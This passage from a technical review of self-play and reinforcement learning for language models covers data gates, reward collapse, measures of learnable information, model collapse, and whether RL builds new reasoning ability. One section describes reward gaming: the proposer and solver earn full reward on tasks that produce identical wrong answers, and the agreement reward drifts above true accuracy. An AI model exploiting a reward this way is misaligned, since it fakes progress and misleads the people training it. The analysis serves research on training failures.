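The researchers then admitted a fraction of the tasks that failed the gate, using the agreement reward and the proposer's claimed outputs. When they admitted 5% of the failed tasks, the gap between reward and true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% when they admitted 20%, but fell to 0.4% when they admitted 40%.

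This collapse did not show in a broader average that included other kinds of problem. With 40% of failed tasks admitted, that average was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%. The gap in training was a much earlier warning sign.

In another run, the gate stayed strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of failed tasks. By step 450, accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% when the gate stayed strict throughout. This gap is odd, because admitting 5% from the start had done almost no harm. Pu and colleagues report no repeat runs, so the difference may be chance.

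The strict gate prevented collapse but not a plateau. Accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as the solver reused stored tasks, and stopped rising after about 440 steps. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs were entering training. Loosening the gate didn't help, and the researchers suggest occasionally adding outside tasks instead.

### A better-informed proposer

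When the gate was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement, Python training collapsed sooner if the proposer's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They think a proposer rewarded this way writes cleaner programs, and that the solver settles on a shared wrong answer more quickly when the programs are cleaner. But they also found that agreement is easiest on faulty tasks, which fits poorly with this explanation.

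The reward formulas suggest that training may also favour tasks that lead the solver to repeat the same wrong answer. A proposer judged by true outputs earns the most when the solver is always wrong, and the solver earns the most when its answers all agree, so a task that leads to 16 identical wrong answers gives both the full reward. This incentive is weaker for a proposer judged by the outputs it claims, because it can also earn the full reward by claiming a wrong output for an ordinary task.

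The effect may not be general. In the small language, the better-informed proposer's solver finished at 38%, compared with 18% for the other.

### New data with nothing to learn

A valid task can still teach the solver nothing. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a loop keeps improving only if each round's data contains more learnable information, meaning patterns that this particular learner can find and reuse.

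Their definition imagines compressing the data X as far as possible with a model P that fits within the learner's limits on size and computation. The total length is

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the model's description, and the second is what remains unpredictable once the model is known. For the P that minimises the total, |P| measures the learnable information, which the paper calls "epiplexity".

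A learner gains little from a million copies of "2 + 2 = 4", because a tiny model can predict them all. It also gains little from a million coin tosses, even though each batch is new, because the outcomes are unpredictable and a tiny model can capture their odds. Worked sums with many digits are more useful because predicting them requires a model of carrying.

How much a model can learn from a task depends on the model. An encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key, and a proof may look random to a weak model but not to a stronger one. A task can therefore be too easy or too hard for a model to learn anything from it.

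As with sharpening, a loop with no outside signal can only make better use of what the model already knows, and Wang and colleagues prove a version of this limit. Liu and colleagues argue that such a loop can still make progress when tasks are easier to set than to solve. For example, multiplying 101 by 103 is easier than factoring 10,403, so a proposer can multiply two numbers to set a factoring problem it couldn't solve itself. If the numbers are too large, though, the solver will get only noise to learn from.

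To test their account, Liu and colleagues ran Absolute Zero for nine rounds on a three-billion-parameter model. On tasks where the solver had to find a program's input, its average reward rose from 0.15 to 0.94. The estimated learnable information rose from about 49,000 bits at the start to 183,000 in the eighth round, then fell back to 49,000 in the ninth. A rising reward was therefore a poor measure of how much the solver could still learn from the tasks.

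This experiment doesn't show that the measure predicts decline, because the paper doesn't report test accuracy for each round. Oddly, the nine estimates for tasks that ask for a program were all either close to 76,000 bits or between 459,000 and 474,000. The method trains a model in several passes over the data and takes its estimate from one of them, so choosing a slightly earlier or later pass might cause such jumps. Liu and colleagues caution that few researchers have tested the measure, and that some learnable patterns may not help with the task.

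### Can the measure predict a decline?

Wang and colleagues use a simpler measure, which they call learnable information gain. After each round, they train a small language model with 160 million parameters on that round's questions and answers. They then compare how well it predicts the next round:

C = average loss per token on the new round − average loss per token on the old round

If the loss is 1.2 on the old data and 1.5 on the new, C is 0.3. The system raises an alarm when C falls below a tenth of its first value and stops training after two such rounds in a row.

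If the small model matched the old data exactly, C would equal

KL(new, old) + H(new) − H(old)

where KL measures how far the new data has moved from the old, and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Suppose half of the old questions are algebra and half geometry, and 90% of the new ones are algebra. Looking only at the choice of topic, KL is 0.37 and entropy falls by 0.37, so C is zero. The data has changed, but only by becoming narrower, so an alarm is reasonable.

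C can be used to detect familiar data, but not to distinguish useful novelty from noise. Random text would raise C because the small model couldn't predict it, even though, according to Liu and colleagues, such text contains almost nothing to learn.

In the six 15-round runs, the alarm came one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. It also came one round before the peak with a Llama model and on a coding task. Four common signals, including reward variance and variety of wording, gave no clear warning in the bare loop.

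The practical advantage over ordinary testing is small. The table shows average accuracy across the six runs:

| When to stop | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| After round 15 | 39.0% |
| When C stays low for two rounds | 46.3% |
| When accuracy on held-out problems stops improving for two rounds, keeping the best version | 47.0% |
| At the true peak, known only afterwards | 47.2% |

C is useful mainly when no held-out problems with known answers are available. Every run eventually declined, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the alarm would stop a loop that was going to keep improving. It also didn't test the simplest alternative, stopping every run after the same small number of rounds. When one run switched from mathematics to coding, the alarm came two rounds after the peak, unless the researchers retrained the small model on the new task.

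Wang and colleagues also used the measure during training, giving more weight to unfamiliar examples. With this weighting and the stopping rule, the smaller model averaged 53.6 on the seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.6 for R-Diverse. The stopping rule contributed more than the weighting. Adding outside problems after the loop had stopped raised the average to 55.7, which supports the idea that the loop had run out of useful material.

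### Collapse on a fixed set of tasks

Performance can also collapse when the tasks never change and a program grades every answer. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on competitive programming problems with REINFORCE. This isn't self-play because there is no proposer, but it shows that the solver's performance can collapse on its own.

In one run with a seven-billion-parameter model, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, but by step 200 it was close to zero. Lin also trained the same model in ten consecutive stretches of 20 steps, repeating the experiment five times. On average, the pass rate peaked at 34% during a stretch and fell to 17% by the end. About 78% of the drop typically happened in a single step, which leaves little time to react.

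Lin's explanation is that training narrows the model to a few patterns that earned rewards, at the expense of its general coding ability. Wang and colleagues measured this kind of narrowing in their bare loop. Between the peak and round 15, pass@8 fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct methods in eight attempts fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

The usual penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model didn't help. In a test with three stretches of 50 steps, runs with a strong penalty ended at 7%, 10% and 8%, while runs without it ended at 6%, 75% and 22%.

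Two other changes worked better over ten stretches:

| Method | Pass rate at the end | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5 |
| REINFORCE, stopping near the peak | 22.2% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 5 |
| GRPO, stopping near the peak | 17.0% | 3 |

GRPO hardly reduced the drop within each stretch, but the model kept more of its progress from one stretch to the next. The combination scored lower because one of its three runs fell to zero in the last stretch. The untrained model passed about 25%, so none of these methods improved it overall on this measure.

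These results show that the data gate can't prevent every collapse. Valid tasks and correct grading remove two causes, but a solver can still train too long on the same rewards.

### Is this the same as model collapse?

Training on generated text can degrade a model even without reinforcement learning. In model collapse, each generation of a model trains on the output of the previous one, and quality falls over time. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) credits the concept to Shumailov and colleagues, who published their results in *Nature* in 2024. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) explains that models forget rare content because generated text tends not to contain it.

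Suppose that 1 of 100 training examples uses an unusual method, and that a model trained on them uses each method as often as it appears in the data. If the next model trains on 100 samples from this one, there is a 37% chance that none of them uses the unusual method. After ten generations, the chance that the method has disappeared is about 84%, and once it is missing from the training data, later models can't recover it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes this process as a progressive loss of information about the real data.

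Keeping the original data should prevent this loss, since the unusual example then stays in every training set. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that collapse no longer occurred when generated data accumulated alongside real data instead of replacing it. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites later work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persisted with mixed data. The findings may conflict partly because the researchers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that grows without limit, so a model could avoid collapse in their sense and still be worse than one trained only on real data.

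A loop that starts without a problem set has no original problems to keep, but it can store its early questions. R-Diverse stores them, and its score fell from 52.6 to 51.2 when the solver trained without them.

A verifier can reject a model's mistakes, so self-play doesn't imitate everything the model writes. In the data-gate experiment, filtering out faulty tasks kept every Python run from collapsing. But filtering for correctness doesn't protect variety, because accepting an unusual correct solution doesn't make the model write more of them. Lin's runs and the bare loop both declined even though their grading was correct.

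The table brings together the causes and the remedies that researchers have tried:

| Cause | Warning sign | Tested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer repeats old questions | More questions need the same method as earlier ones | Comparing solution methods across all rounds gave 52.6 instead of 42.9 after five rounds, but accuracy still fell in longer runs |
| Faulty tasks enter training | The agreement reward rises above true accuracy | Running each program twice and rejecting failures prevented collapse in Python, but not a plateau |
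| New data resembles the last round | A small model trained on the last round predicts the new one just as well | Stopping early gave 46.3% instead of 39.0%, and outside problems added about 2 points in a separate test |
| The solver trains too long on the same rewards | The pass rate drops suddenly, and correct solutions become less varied | Stopping near the peak or using GRPO nearly doubled the final pass rate, while penalties for moving away from a reference copy failed |
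| Generated text replaces real data | Rare content disappears | Keeping the original data prevented collapse in some studies but not in others |

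## Does self-play create new ability or bring out what pretraining left?

AlphaGo Zero started with random weights, so all that its network learned about Go came from its own games. A "zero-data" language model starts with what it learned from human text during pretraining. When such a model improves, self-play may have added new ability, or it may have made the model better at using what it had already learned. Absolute Zero's larger gains with larger models fit both explanations, because a larger model retains more from pretraining and also learns new things more easily.

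Most research on this question studies models trained on problems written by people, with a program checking the answers. It still applies to self-play because the solver in a loop like Absolute Zero learns from its rewards in the same way as those models.

### What happens with hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but with hundreds of attempts the base models caught up or overtook them. The paper concludes that this training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach.

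ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a model for much longer, supports the opposite view. Its developers argue that long training can enable a model to solve problems that the base model could not solve even with many attempts, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026).

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 120 AIME problems:

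| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

For example, suppose a model solves each of ten problems in 2% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises the solve rate to 90% on five of the problems and lowers it to zero on the others, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%. The lost problems matter in a self-play loop because a solver that never succeeds at a problem gets no reward to learn from.

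Pass@k at large k also counts lucky guesses as successes. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) raises this objection for mathematics problems with short numerical answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@256 of about 23%. Luck may help the base model more than the trained one, because the base model tries more different answers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 16 attempts at a problem produced an average of 9.4 different final answers before training and 8.0 after.

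A model that fails a problem many times may still be able to solve it. Sundaram and colleagues' untrained model later solved a few problems that it had failed 128 times.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, also presents a theoretical argument that reinforcement learning can't create ability. If the base model never produces a correct answer, training has no success to reinforce, so it can only select among answers the model already gives. The premise is right, but the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a Go network with random weights also gives every legal move some probability. With 250 choices per move, a random player would find a particular sequence of 100 good moves about once in 10^240 games. AlphaGo Zero learned to play such sequences routinely, and few people would say that training only selected an ability the random network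 already had. A better test is whether the starting model could find a solution in a practical number of attempts.

### Where the gains come from

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the models they had started from, which could already write out long reasoning. He divided each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing: giving an answer before reaching the length limit.
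- Reliability: being right more often after finishing.
- Reach: solving problems that the starting model had finished eight times and got wrong every time. Yang subtracts the reverse case, in which only the starting model succeeds.

When the starting models often hit the token limit, most of the gain from training came from finishing answers within it. On one group of problems where training had helped, the trained models scored 68% with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, compared with 44% for the starting models. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%. When the starting models already had enough tokens to finish, the gain came mainly from more reliable answers.

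Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. Only five held up after further attempts and a reading of the solutions.

Training on stronger models' reasoning had already widened what these starting models could solve, so the result may not apply to ordinary base models. The result for ProRL v2, a later version of ProRL, depends on how reach is defined. Its reach is 6.7 points if the unsolved problems include those the starting model never got right but on which it sometimes hit the output limit. It might have solved some of these with a higher limit.

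Zhang and colleagues ran the base model and the trained model side by side and compared their most likely tokens at each position. They used the trained model's token where the two differed, at about 4% of positions, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. This hybrid recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain in pass@1.

Those few choices had large effects, because the base model continued from each one. The hybrid's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, clearly more than the trained model, but its lead over the base model could be chance. Better choices are therefore possible without the full loss of variety that training caused, although the hybrid has to run two models at every step.

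### New procedures from familiar steps

Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a small transformer to test whether reinforcement learning can build something that pretraining did not contain. The model's task was to shorten strings of letters using fixed rules. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the string "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The pretraining data contained only single steps like these.

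During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a string to a target letter within 256 tokens. It earned a reward for ending on the right letter in the right format, even if some steps broke the rules. The harder puzzles were too long to solve one rule at a time. At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 puzzles in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve puzzles at those levels within 16 attempts.

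The model learned shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". Single steps became more reliable first, and shortcuts overtook them after about 12,500 training iterations. Because the researchers knew all the rules, they could check that these shortcuts were valid.

Training only on successful attempts, much as STaR does, improved the model faster at first but then levelled off. The model learned to copy every step in a successful solution, including invalid ones. GRPO also learns from failures. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. An invalid step that appears in one success and four failures gets a total of about −0.6, so training discourages it. A valid shortcut that appears in one success and one failure gets about +1.2.

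The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits, using made-up symbols whose meanings it had to learn. On four levels of puzzles too long for single steps, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 within 16 attempts. Before reinforcement learning, it had rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts. In 7 of 9 test circuits, it also correctly used a shortcut that nobody had shown it and that training had never required. The shortcut reduces "X or (exactly one of Y and Y)" to X, because the part in brackets is always false.

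These experiments are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than select complete solutions the model already had. But the puzzles were hard only because of the length limit. With a longer limit, the starting models might have solved them step by step, and Yang would count that kind of gain as finishing. Reinforcement learning can therefore build new procedures, even if few published models solve problems that were truly beyond their starting models.

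*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that new abilities can come from improving simpler ones. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete it about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will complete it 12% of the time. Completing the whole solution is then a new ability in practice, even though the model could already do each step some of the time.

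Agents that use tools may gain more this way, because they can act on what each call returns. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) extends pass@k to count rounds of interaction as well as attempts. It found that training made only a small number of additional problems solvable at k = 64.

### What the starting model needs

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) identifies four habits that help a model improve through reinforcement learning: checking its work, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. On Countdown, a number puzzle, checking and backtracking mattered most. Models that lacked these habits improved much more from reinforcement learning if they first had a small amount of training on examples of them.

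A model also has to use a habit at the right times. Zhang and colleagues' trained model wrote "Wait" about six times per answer, often before checking a step. When they forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Making it start every answer with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised accuracy to 13.2%.

In *RL-STaR*, Chang and Lee (2024) analyse mathematically how good a model must be before a loop like STaR can improve it. They also give conditions under which the loop reaches the best possible reasoning, and explain how the model can improve despite occasional wrong steps. In tests on three small models, the measured rewards followed the predicted curves.

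A simplified example shows why there can be a threshold. Suppose a problem has two steps, and the model has to choose a plus or minus sign at each. Two wrong signs cancel out, so a filter that checks only the final answer keeps solutions with both signs right and solutions with both signs wrong. If the model chooses each sign correctly with probability p, the share of correct signs in the solutions that pass is

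p²/(p² + (1 − p)²)

If the model learns to match these solutions exactly, repeating the loop gives:

| Signs correct at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 31% | 16% | 4% |

The first model improves even though some of its training solutions are wrong. The last model learns to make both mistakes, while its final answers become more accurate.

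Pretraining also has to present skills in a useful form. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often one shortening step followed another in their pretraining data, which contained no human writing. Models trained on longer runs of such steps learned shortcuts earlier and used them more. Including more shortening steps without the longer runs didn't have the same effect, so the models needed examples of a procedure being carried through.

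### Self-play from random weights

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* tests how much a model can learn without any human text. Two small transformers, a generator and a learner, start with random weights. The generator writes programs in a minimal language that can in principle express any computation. Each program prints a series of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), and the learner trains to predict each byte from the ones before it. Computers store text, images and sound as bytes, so the researchers could test the learner on real files it had never trained on.

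The generator needs a reward for programs that are worth learning from. Rewarding difficulty would favour random bytes, which teach nothing. The paper instead uses gradients, as CompassPlay does, but compares them with the learner's own progress rather than with problems chosen by people. In round e, a program's reward is

|g · P(θ_past − θ_now)|

where g is the learner's gradient on the program's output, θ_now is its current weights, θ_past is its weights from round e/2, and P scales each weight's change by the optimiser's current step size. A program the learner has mastered has a gradient close to zero, so it earns little. Noise also earns little, because its gradient has little to do with the direction in which the learner has been moving.

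By round 512, the generator had written programs that printed Fibonacci-like sequences, in which each number is the sum of the two before it (with values wrapping around to 0 after 255). The researchers found no such program among 164 million random programs.

The table gives the prediction error, in bits per byte, of learners with one million parameters. Lower is better, and a learner that gives all 256 byte values equal probability scores 8.

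| Test data | Trained with self-play | Trained on random programs |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 |
| C program code | 4.16 | 7.92 |
| Images | 5.96 | 7.83 |
| Recorded speech | 2.27 | 3.93 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The learner also picked up new tasks from examples in its input, without further training. After about eight examples of adding two numbers, it could usually add a new pair.

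With more computation C, the error followed the curve

L(C) = E + A·C^(−b)

where E is the level it approaches, and A and b are constants fitted to the results. For web text, b was about 0.12, so ten times as much computation removed about a quarter of the error above E. Published values for models trained directly on text range from about 0.05 to 0.10. This compares only how fast the models improve. The self-play learner approaches a higher error because it has never seen a word of English, while large language models reach less than 1 bit per byte on text.

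Another experiment measured how much real data self-play could replace. The researchers took a 24-million-parameter learner trained by self-play and trained it further on real files, alongside an otherwise identical network that started from random weights. The self-play learner needed 421 million tokens of image data instead of 588 million, and 320 million tokens of audio instead of 496 million. That is about a third less data, but the comparison leaves out the computation spent on self-play. The gap in error between the two networks had also narrowed considerably by the end of training.

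The models were tiny by current standards. The researchers used real text and DNA to choose the training settings, but not to train the models. On text and code, training on artificial grammars designed by people worked better than self-play, but self-play did better on images, music and speech.

### Learning from experience

In the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that AI systems should learn mainly from their own experience. They think human data is running out as a source of progress in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that it can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. In their view, a system should act in the world over long periods and learn from measurable results rather than people's opinions of its answers.

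Yang and colleagues add that expert-labelled data is expensive and that human feedback may become less useful once a model is as good as the people judging it.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* distinguishes patterns that appear in many kinds of data, such as repetition and nesting, from facts about a particular world, such as which words a language uses or how a drug affects patients. A model can learn the patterns from programs it writes itself, but the facts have to come from that world, which limits what a model can learn through self-play alone. This limit doesn't apply to Go, because the rules contain all the information about the game.

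Silver and Sutton's proposal is compatible with this limit, because experience of the world also brings in outside information. The disagreement is over how much of that information still has to come from people or stronger models.

A few worked solutions from a teacher may be enough to extend the range of problems a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave five models a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what they could solve in 256 attempts. They then used reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty, and ran the whole process three times. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the teacher's help from that of the better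 choice of problems.

Yang's results are less encouraging. He trained an eight-billion-parameter model on physics problems it almost never solved, and tried five ways of telling it how to set up the problems. None clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning on new problems. Two published models trained with hints also gained less than 2 points of reach.

How quickly a system can gain experience also affects how much it can do without human data. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in three days, but a drug trial can take years and can't be repeated millions of times. In such fields, human records contain results that would be slow and expensive for an AI system to collect again.
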